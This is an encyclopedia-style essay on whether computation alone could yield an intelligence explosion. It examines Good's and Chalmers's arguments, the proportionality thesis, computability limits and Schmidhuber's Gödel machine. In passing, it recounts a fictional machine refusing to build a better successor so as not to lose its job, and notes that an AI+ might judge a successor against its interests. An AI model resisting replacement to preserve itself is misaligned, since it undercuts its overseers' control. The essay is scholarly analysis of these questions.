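# Whether computation alone can produce an intelligence explosion, and what this presupposes about causation and agency

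## What would it mean for computation alone to produce an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in the late 1950s and gave it its best-known form in 1965. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether computers running programs would be enough to produce one, or whether it would also take laboratories, factories and people. Another disagreement, a philosophical one, is over whether someone who predicts an explosion must also take a position on what causes are, whether the future is fixed, and whether anyone acts freely.

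In this debate, intelligence usually means what a system can do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) measured intelligence wholly by behaviour, which let him leave aside whether a machine is conscious. He also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which fast computers design faster ones. On his usage, a machine that only does the same thinking in half the time is faster but no more intelligent.

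### Good's argument

The famous version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

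Good's "unquestionably" applies to the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed. He thought it only "more probable than not" that anyone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. In arguing for the explosion, he also moved from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, and a machine may have an ability that it never uses.

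Good knew of one such case from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. His reply addresses the fear of being replaced, but it does not apply to a machine with no interest in any kind of improvement.

Good was writing against people who saw no point in building intelligent machines. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody should bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a bad buy, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, though he gave no calculation for the factor of two.

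An earlier version comes from a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that was good enough to work on the design of a better machine, at which point an explosion would "clearly" occur. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. He also thought that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go in a short time from having no very good machines to having a great many.

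### Programs, computations and self-improvement

A program is a list of instructions that a machine can follow, and a computation is what happens when a machine follows them. Today's language models each consist of a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Developers find the numbers by training, which is another computation, in which a program adjusts the numbers little by little over a great many examples. Making a new AI system therefore already consists largely of writing and running programs, which is why people take seriously the idea that programs might do all of it.

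In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements to itself or to a successor increase the ability to make further improvements. A successor is the next system in the chain, either a modified copy or a newly built system. The idea is older than the term, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces it back "at least" to Good's 1965 paper. In that paper, Good referred to three of his earlier pieces, the oldest a 1951 book review. Chalmers found a fictional antecedent in John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution".

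Good had already described the recursive part in the IBM lecture. He said that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and an organisation can learn to improve that one too, "and so on". For example, a student who works through exercises gets better at algebra. If she notices that testing herself works better than rereading the textbook, she also gets better at learning, and the gain carries over to whatever she studies next.

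This does not require one program to rewrite its own code. The improvement can run through a whole research organisation, with one AI system writing training software, another checking the results, and people choosing the projects and paying for the machines. The process becomes self-reinforcing if the next model does more of that work or does it better. There is no settled view of how much human work the term allows. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 whose members soon found that they had different things in mind. He asks whether the term still applies if people carry out some of the steps, which he thinks already describes AI development today, and whether it applies if people only supply new hardware and approve the AI's proposals. Both cases count under the definition above, as long as each round of improvement adds to the ability to make the next.

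Conitzer ran a small trial that does not yet count as an intelligence explosion. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, from scratch, in its computing environment. The system did so after a single prompt with no real detail on how to proceed. When he asked for a better model, it tried various changes, apparently with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the system that had made it and could not have taken over the job. Conitzer attributes this largely to scale, since an ordinary user gets little computing power.

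Recursion does not guarantee an explosion either. If each round of improvement brings half the gain of the previous round, improvement never stops, but the total gain never reaches twice the first. Conitzer says one possible outcome is that the process fizzles out in this way and leaves somewhat better AI of much the same kind.

AI companies now treat recursive self-improvement as a practical aim. Conitzer names Recursive, a company wholly devoted to it, along with Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and reports that the major AI companies are also giving it serious attention. He is less sure that today's systems could design a significantly more capable successor on their own, and outsiders have little direct evidence that they could.

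### Three meanings of "computation alone"

The claim that computation alone could produce an intelligence explosion can mean three things, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

1. The *program claim*: the improving system is nothing but a running program.
2. The *isolation claim*: the program receives nothing from outside except power and existing hardware.
3. The *neutrality claim*: one can explain the process without taking a side on causation or free will.

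A program might design new medicines and also its own successors. Each week it sends a list of molecules to a laboratory, technicians test them, and the program trains its next version on the measurements. Only programs do the improving, so the program claim holds. The isolation claim fails because the measurements come from the laboratory, not from processing on the existing machines. A chess program that improves by playing against copies of itself comes much closer to isolation, because the rules of chess determine who wins and no outside measurement is needed.

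Good's argument needs neither the program claim nor the isolation claim. The machine he described in 1965 would combine a vast artificial neural network, its parts perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, with an ordinary computer. A human instructor would teach it by positive and negative reinforcement. It would have senses and perhaps artificial limbs, and so would be "something of a robot". A reluctant machine would also get the new equipment for improving itself from outside. Good declined to guess what principles the designers of later machines would use. Chalmers writes more explicitly that nothing in the idea requires an AI to be a computational system. If brains turned out to depend on physical processes that no program can reproduce, engineers might still build machines that use those processes.

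Good came close to the isolation claim in one passage of his IBM lecture. He said that an automaton able to detect that it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could "reward" itself, and could then sometimes improve without making any outward response. This depends on the automaton being able to tell when a classification is better. Good knew how to write a test of improvement for simple cases, such as points that fall into clusters, but admitted that such a test was hard to find for more general material.

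### Causes, agents and fixed futures

The argument for an intelligence explosion rests on three assertions that touch old philosophical disputes: better designers cause better designs, systems will use the abilities they have, and an explosion will follow. These assertions complicate the neutrality claim. An engineer can explain how a lift works without a theory of causation, and it seems that a computer scientist should be able to explain an intelligence explosion in the same way.

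One family of theories explains causation through probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives their central idea as the claim that causes change the probabilities of their effects. This suits cases such as smoking and lung cancer, which the encyclopedia also discusses, because not every smoker develops the disease. But a change in probability doesn't always indicate a cause. Rain is more likely when a barometer's needle has fallen, even though the needle does not cause the rain. One can test this by pushing the needle down by hand and watching whether it rains. This is an intervention, which means setting one variable from outside, while leaving the rest of the system alone, to see what changes.

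A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as "if the alarm had not rung, she would have missed the train". Suppose that a company's new AI system designs a better successor than the old system did, in a year when the company also doubled its computing power. The new system deserves the credit only if the old one would have done worse with the same computing power and data.

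Good had a theory of his own about such matters, which he published in 1961 and 1962 as "A Causal Calculus". Good did use it in the 1965 paper, though not for the explosion. He used it to describe how the firing of one group of neurons in the brain leads another group to fire, as part of his account of memory and meaning. One of his measures, the "intrinsic" tendency of an event F to cause an event E, comes to

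K(E : F) = log [ P(not E) / P(not E, given F) ],

where P stands for probability, and the laws of nature and the state of the world just before F form the fixed background. Suppose that a group of neurons fires half the time, and three-quarters of the time when another group has just fired. The chance that it stays silent drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and the measure is log 2. If the other group makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the measure is zero.

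Good never put the explosion itself into this form, but it can be done by letting F be the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine and E the explosion. If E follows "unquestionably", the probability of no explosion, given F, is zero, and the measure is infinite. That is a remarkably strong claim about an event that has never occurred, especially from a statistician who spent much of the paper on how to estimate the probabilities of such events.

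The assertion that systems will use their abilities relies on the idea of an agent, a system whose behaviour is explained by its goals and its information about how to reach them. A man takes an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and has seen the forecast. If either the wish or the forecast were different, he would leave it at home. Chalmers assumes that someone with a capacity will use it if sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances, and he lists disinclination among the things that could prevent an explosion. Some philosophers think an agent needs more than goals and information, such as free will. Good wrote a short note on free will and the speed of computation in 1971.

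The remaining assertion, that the result will follow, sounds like a claim about fate. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix one future, much as the spacing of a row of dominoes and the first push fix every fall. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. For example, a woman might order tea because she likes it and nobody is forcing her. A compatibilist can call her choice free even if her upbringing and brain made it certain, while an incompatibilist cannot.

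Good's theory of the brain does not depend on whether determinism is true. His formula picks out the group of neurons that receives the greatest total causal force. Good wrote that this group is the most likely to fire next if chance plays a part in the brain, and is certain to fire if determinism is true. The formula does rely on a disputed view of causation, because it measures causes by probabilities.

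An outcome is inevitable if it will come about whatever anyone chooses, so it can be determined without being inevitable. Tonight's sunset is inevitable in this sense, but catching a train is not, even in a deterministic world, because a passenger who catches it by running would have missed it if she had walked. Similarly, the past might determine every step by which a research group builds an improving system, grows alarmed and switches it off. The group's decision would still be the reason no explosion took place.

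## What does the standard argument assume?

Good moved in one sentence from what an ultraintelligent machine could design to what would happen. Chalmers replaced that sentence with a list of premises in a 2010 paper, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In *Introduction*, his preface to a journal symposium on the paper, Awret (2012) credited Chalmers with the first detailed philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion.

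The argument uses three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, the premises are:

1. People will build human-level AI before long, unless a defeater stops them.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater stops it.
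3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater stops it.

It follows that there will be superintelligence, absent defeaters. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

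A defeater is anything that stops a system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents an explosion, because the argument would then conclude only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. If better machines turned out to be no better at designing machines, the third premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater.

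### Reaching human-level AI

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the emulation argument. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce the person's behavior. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He concludes that the emulation will count as human-level AI because it will behave much as a person does.

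Several well-known objections to artificial intelligence seem to block this argument. J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, shows that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block objected to a different claim, arguing that even a perfect emulation might have no mind.

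Chalmers believes that all these objections fail, but his argument does not depend on their failing. Even if Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose are right about computers, the AI in his argument need not be a computer. Searle and Block could also be right about minds, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. By that measure, a machine that designs better chips than any engineer is a better chip designer, whether or not it understands what a chip is.

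Chalmers doesn't assert the program claim. Given these replies, anyone who wants to use the argument to defend it would have to add the premise that every system in the chain can be a program, and would then have to answer Lucas and Penrose after all.

The emulation argument also assumes that no nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways that nobody could reproduce. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this form but does not regard the matter as settled. The argument does not assume determinism, because the laws that govern the brain's parts could be probabilistic.

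His other support for the first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a difficulty with this argument. Anyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion, so our existence is little evidence of the odds. As Awret reports, Shulman and Bostrom tried to defend the argument by looking at traits that evolved more than once on Earth, together with some contested reasoning about probability. They concluded that human-level intelligence is not an exceedingly improbable outcome on a planet like ours. Chalmers found this reasonable, but in his 2012 reply to the symposium he relied mainly on emulation and only secondarily on evolution.

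Other contributors objected to emulation itself. In Awret's summary, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is not computational, and Francis Heylighen argued that it cannot be separated from its surroundings. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robot body and a culture, or emulate the surroundings along with the brain. That would take longer. He allowed a century for individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and one more for the body and its environment, calling these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

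The first premise is easier to believe now than it was then. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that building human-level AI has stopped being "far-fetched speculation" over the last decade. The systems behind this change came from machine learning, one of several possible routes Chalmers had listed, and brain emulation contributed little.

### Going beyond the human level

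How people build human-level AI matters for the second premise. Chalmers argues that they will use an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, and that they will then improve it. He notes that human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain would not be more intelligent than the original.

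So brain emulation, the method that best supports the first premise, gives little direct support to the second. Chalmers answers that emulated brains would still speed up the search for an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware or letting researchers experiment on them. This is plausible, but it is a further claim about what research would achieve. Machine learning doesn't require a search for another method, since developers can change the learning algorithm or extend the training.

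In *Theorem (informal statement)*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argued that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. That would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly, which most computer scientists believe is false. But McDermott's formal definition requires programs that quickly solve every problem, up to an ever larger size, in a notoriously hard class. A program could design better than any engineer without doing that. Chalmers also pointed out that he needs extendible methods only to take AI from the human level to somewhat above it. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods after that.

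It is possible that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that nobody can build minds better than their own. Chalmers finds both unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the limit. In Chalmers and Dennett's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he called all the human minds that have ever existed the "tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. The size of that space is some reason to expect that it contains better minds, though it does not show how to build them.

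### The step that repeats

The explosion comes from the third premise, which Chalmers supports with a proof by induction, showing that each step leads to another. He calls the first AI+ system AI(1) and its creator, which may be human, AI(0). The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. For later steps, AI(n+1) is a significantly more intelligent system that AI(n) creates.

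The argument must then justify the inductive step, that whenever AI(n) exists, AI(n+1) will exist too. Most of the justification consists of definitions, but the substantive part is a claim about ability, that if AI(n) is significantly more intelligent than AI(n−1), it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AI(n−1) can create. AI(1) can therefore create a more intelligent system than AI(0) could, AI(2) can create a more intelligent system than AI(1) could, and so on until superintelligence.

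The claim about ability relies on the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. To show how much depends on this thesis, the table below compares three ways the gain per round might develop, each starting from 10%. The figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Gain in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Upper limit |
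|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | about 13,800 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the round) | 1.33 | 1.67 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 |

With a steady 10% gain per round, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds. If the gain halves each time, the total gain never passes about 21%. The middle row shows that improvement can continue without an upper limit and still be too slow for an explosion. A hundredfold increase there would take about 60 billion billion rounds, or roughly two million years at a million rounds a second.

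McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, raised the case in the bottom row. He concluded that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every increase to be at least δ, so the total cannot approach a limit.

Chalmers is right as a point of logic, but the definition does not make large steps any easier to take. Suppose that AI(1) is ten points ahead of its creator, and the best machine it can build is only five points ahead of AI(1). That machine does not qualify as AI(2), so the sequence stops at AI(1). The argument does not contain the formal mistake that McDermott thought he had found, but his worry can be restated as a doubt about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers accepts that the thesis is open to question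 and says that the success of his argument may largely depend on it.

The thesis also depends on the scale. If five successive machines score 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on a test of design ability, each scores twice as much as the one before, as proportionality requires. If we count doublings instead, the scores become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gains are then 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the machines seem to show diminishing returns. Chalmers admits that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there is another on which it fails. He asks for a measure that fits what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and on which enough steps add up to something worth calling superintelligence. That is a fair request, but there is no agreed scale that runs from a mouse to a physicist and an equal distance beyond.

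### Does greater intelligence make a better designer?

Chalmers argues only briefly for proportionality. He suggests that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

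Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections to this example. First, it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Framing the example entirely in terms of design ability does not help much, since it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and the average person was small.

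Both objections succeed against the example, but they weaken the thesis less, because Chalmers says it need only hold within some class of systems and for enough rounds to reach superintelligence. On the figures above, reaching the target of a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds at 10% each. One anecdote about Turing is weak evidence that the thesis holds for even that many. Thorstad also gathers evidence from other fields that research gets harder as it goes on.

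*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes and tries to answer the AI researcher Toby Walsh's objection that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. A chess champion, for example, may have no idea how to make anyone a better chess player. Good would reply that an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including improving intelligence. This means the machine would be better than people at improving intelligence, but it doesn't establish how much better, or whether further improvement will by then have become even harder.

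Later authors address that last point by splitting the proportionality thesis in two. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses one quantity for how much greater capability raises research productivity, and another, "frontier hardness", for how quickly further improvement gets harder as capability advances. A machine might be twice as good a designer as its predecessor and still make less progress if the next improvement is three times as hard to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) disputes Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds. In its models, the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

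Chalmers has two further answers to diminishing returns. First, he says designers can spot a promising kind of design some distance away and leap to it, as well as improve a system by small steps. Second, even if returns diminish, he says speed and numbers could make up much of the difference. A being that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would, he argues, be many levels beyond us. This may be true, but it changes the conclusion, because Chalmers had said that speed does not count as intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) tried to distinguish a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers conceded to him that the boundary is not easy to draw.

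Few people have examined the thesis philosophically. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's 26 responses concentrated on proportionality. At least one contributor seems to have touched on it, since Awret reports in his preface that Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. More recently, Tom Davidson and a co-author answered critics in *Rebooting the singularity* by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They think the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety, and they model mathematically when the strong growth would occur.

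### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to work for teaching too. Chalmers wrote this up as a parody. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

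People have long taught teachers, and no such explosion has occurred. Chalmers suggests two possible reasons. First, it is far from clear that we can produce a superteacher, because we know how to train ordinary teachers but may have no way to extend the method. Second, a teacher who is 10% better than her colleague may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching than the colleague's pupils. At some point the capacity of the pupil's brain sets a limit.

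The parody is a serious objection to Good's original argument. The two have the same form, so if Good's argument were valid as it stands, the teaching version would be valid too. Anyone who accepts the argument about machines but rejects the one about teachers must be relying on an assumption that Good left out. The objection doesn't defeat Chalmers's version, because he states the missing assumption, proportionality, which could hold for AI design even if it is false of teaching.

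There is reason to expect this difference, because a teacher works on a brain she did not build and cannot enlarge, while a designer of AI systems can change how a system learns, give it more memory, and make a thousand copies of the best one. But some of these advantages depend on hardware. Under the isolation claim, the improving program can rewrite its successor's software but cannot give it a bigger computer, which puts the program in a position a little closer to the teacher's.

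### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some critics reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. At a discussion recounted in *The Singularity, Again*, a participant identified only as Ned suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Chalmers offers such critics a version of the argument that needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself and a capacity H that people care about and that correlates with G. G might be programming ability, for example, and H the ability to reason about some scientific subject.

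Write G(x) for how much of capacity G a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. We can create something with more of G than we have, so that G′(us) is greater than G(us). And for any two later systems a and b in the chain, if G(a) is greater than G(b), then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

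The second condition is proportionality again, in exact form. Suppose our own programming ability is 1 and we build a system at 1.1. The best system it can build is at least 1.1 times as good as the best we can build, so it is at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The next can reach 1.331, and so on without limit.

The link between G and H can be much looser. The argument requires only that, for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If a hundredfold increase in scientific reasoning required a thousandfold increase in programming ability, the process would need 73 rounds of 10% improvement instead of 49.

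This version replaces intelligence with programming ability, which is easier to test, but it does not answer the objection that intelligence is a bag of tricks. If programming itself consists of many separate skills, there may be no single capacity G that amplifies itself, and each skill may need its own breakthrough. There may also be a G that brings no interesting capacity H with it. A machine might become very good at programming but remain a poor diplomat. Chalmers replies that it could still be good at creating diplomats. Programming ability needs to go along only with the ability to create systems that have H, which seems more likely, even when H is as remote from programming as being happy. He regards the strength of such links as an open question.

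Chalmers also derives his list of obstacles from the reformulated argument. With *structural* obstacles, no capacity amplifies itself, because intelligence has a limit, people have not yet reached the takeoff point, or returns diminish. With *correlation* obstacles, a capacity does amplify itself, but nothing else of interest increases with it. With *manifestation* obstacles, which are the defeaters, systems have the capacity but never use it. Chalmers thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious.

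### Causes and capacities

Chalmers avoids disputes about consciousness and about whether minds are computers, but he still needs a causal claim at every step. The greater ability of AI(n) has to be the reason AI(n+1) is better than anything AI(n−1) could have made. It is not enough for each system to come after a less intelligent one. This comparison is counterfactual, and extra computing power can confound it.

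Suppose that a company's old AI system needs 100 machine-hours to find an improvement, and its new system needs 120 to find the next one of the same size. If the company has meanwhile gone from one machine to two, the wait falls from 100 hours to 60, even though the improvement takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) would not count this as a "recursive gain", even if newspapers reported that AI was accelerating its own development. A system achieves a recursive gain when it helps to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets further on the same resources and information. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

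Chalmers's argument doesn't require a particular theory of causation. It can leave open whether causes are things that raise probabilities or things that an intervention would reveal. But it does require a difference between a system that improves its successor and one that merely happens to come before it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good's argument already includes the idea that the design step can be repeated. The causal link must hold each time the step is repeated.

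Chalmers moves from "can" to "will" by assuming, in a footnote, that capacity, motivation and favourable circumstances are together enough for action. The only possible defeaters are then missing or contrary motives and unfavourable circumstances. He treats "can" as something close to "would if motivated", which is a well-known and disputed position on free will.

This account also makes it very easy for a system to count as having a capacity. A program that could write a better program, but has no goals and sits idle until someone types a request, has the capacity and lacks the motivation. The argument makes no prediction about such a program unless a person supplies the request. Chalmers thinks that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. People might decide against building AI+ or forbid others to build it, and an AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interests.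 A proponent could reply that one AI+ with a strong wish to create greater AI+ would be enough. Chalmers agrees that this may well be correct if such a system comes first, but earlier systems might stop one that comes later.

On circumstances, Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" for lack of resources such as energy, but he expects the supply to last for many generations of AI+. He concedes in a footnote that the line is blurry between a system that has a capacity but is badly placed to use it and one that never had the capacity. A shortage of resources could count as either, but he says this hardly matters for his purposes.

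Whether a shortage of hardware counts as a defeater or as a lack of capacity matters a great deal to the isolation claim. Suppose a program works out a better design for its successor, but training the successor would take ten times as many chips as the program has. If the shortage is a defeater, then "absent defeaters" means that somebody supplies the chips, and the argument doesn't establish what the program could do without them. If the shortage means the program lacks the capacity, then the proportionality thesis has to hold on a fixed stock of machines, and Chalmers offers no argument for that.

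## Do the limits of computation and proof block self-improvement?

Some problems are unsolvable by any computer, regardless of its speed or memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If a limit of this kind applied to designing intelligent machines, the proportionality thesis would be false, and no amount of extra hardware would help.

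The proof that no program solves the halting problem is short. If a checker could always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker answers about it. The checker is therefore wrong about D, so no such checker exists.

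### Bringsjord's argument from computational classes

Computer scientists sort machines into classes by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers belong to the class of Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A machine that solved the halting problem would belong to a higher, "super-Turing" class, and nobody has built one.

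In the 2012 symposium, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used these classes to attack the argument for an intelligence explosion. As Chalmers restates it, Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing machine, so a series of AI systems that starts at the Turing level will never reach superintelligence. Bringsjord also argued that people are super-Turing while AI is restricted to the Turing level, in which case AI could not even match us.

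Chalmers's most important reply is that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If people are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that anyone is close to the highest intelligence possible in that class. A defender of Bringsjord could say that a machine that stays in its class never does anything fundamentally new, but in that sense neither does a chess grandmaster compared with a beginner. Chalmers defined superintelligence by its distance from human ability, and a machine could cover that distance without solving the halting problem.

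Chalmers also argues that a Turing-level machine could create a super-Turing one, if nature allows such machines. Computability theory limits only what a machine can produce from its own resources and its digital inputs and outputs. An AI that could observe and manipulate physical processes might send a laboratory a computable series of instructions for building a device that no program could imitate.

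This second reply supports neither the isolation claim, because an isolated program has no laboratory, nor the program claim, because a super-Turing successor would not be a program. But if there is as much room for improvement within the Turing class as Chalmers thinks, neither claim depends on this reply.

In response to Bringsjord's other argument, Chalmers sees little reason to think that people are super-Turing. Even if they are, he replies, AI need not be a computer. A defender of the program claim cannot use that second reply, and so has to answer the arguments that people can do more than any program.

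Lucas and Penrose based their versions on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so every program that proves theorems corresponds to one. For any consistent system strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that in effect means "this system cannot prove G". The system cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that people can see that G is true, and so can do something the system cannot.

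The usual reply is that people can see that G is true only if they can see that the system is consistent. The system can prove that *if* it is consistent, then G is true, so the person's only advantage is knowing that it is consistent. A mathematician may well know this about a small system of arithmetic. But a system that captured everything a mathematician can do would be vast, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it contained a contradiction.

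In 1995, Chalmers published an analysis of why such arguments fail. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a debate book in which Bringsjord is to take the other, argues more modestly that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting proof. A sound argument can go unaccepted for a long time, but for now, an objection to the program claim that relies on Lucas or Penrose has a disputed premise.

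### Can a machine check its successor?

A system that redesigns itself needs some way to tell whether the new version is better, and the halting problem limits this more directly. By Rice's theorem, which follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, no procedure can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what a program computes for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

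To see why this covers improvement, suppose someone had a general test for whether a successor is better than the present system. Take a successor B that is better, and any program P. Build another successor, C, that runs P, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like B. If P stops, C gives all of B's answers after a delay. If P never stops, C never answers anything. The test would therefore show whether P stops, and since P could be any program, it would solve the halting problem.

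Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for self-improving programs. If a program passes by reaching a set score, and the score depends only on what the program computes, then any evaluator that always finishes will approve some programs that fail or reject some that pass.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right for every program, but we can still check particular programs. A program with no loops or recursion, for example, obviously stops. An engineer can replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one and prove that the two always give the same result. A cautious system could accept only the successors it had verified. It would lose some real improvements, though we can't tell from the theorem how many. Human engineers have improved AI for decades without a general test.

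A time limit can also make questions about a successor decidable. For example, one can find out whether it can solve 60 of 100 set problems, with an hour for each, by running it for 100 hours and counting. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use such a limit themselves, by having their programs evaluate only a limited number of steps. But a successor that works well for a million steps may still fail in a longer trial.

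### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious attempt to do without trials is a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the contributors to the symposium. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

1. The machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment, which may be a poor one, and with a proof searcher.
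2. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. The utility of a situation is the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life, which ends at time T:
 u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ],
 where r is the reward at each moment and E is the expected value.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and runs short programs that write proofs about them.
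4. It looks for a proof that, at some moment t very soon,
 u(rewrite at t) > u(do not rewrite at t).
5. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Until then, the original program carries on.

The proof searcher works in rounds and gives most of its time to short programs. Each proof-writing program w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs, and in round i it runs for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. For example, in round 10 a program with a probability of 1/4 gets 256 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a single step. Even longer programs start running in later rounds.

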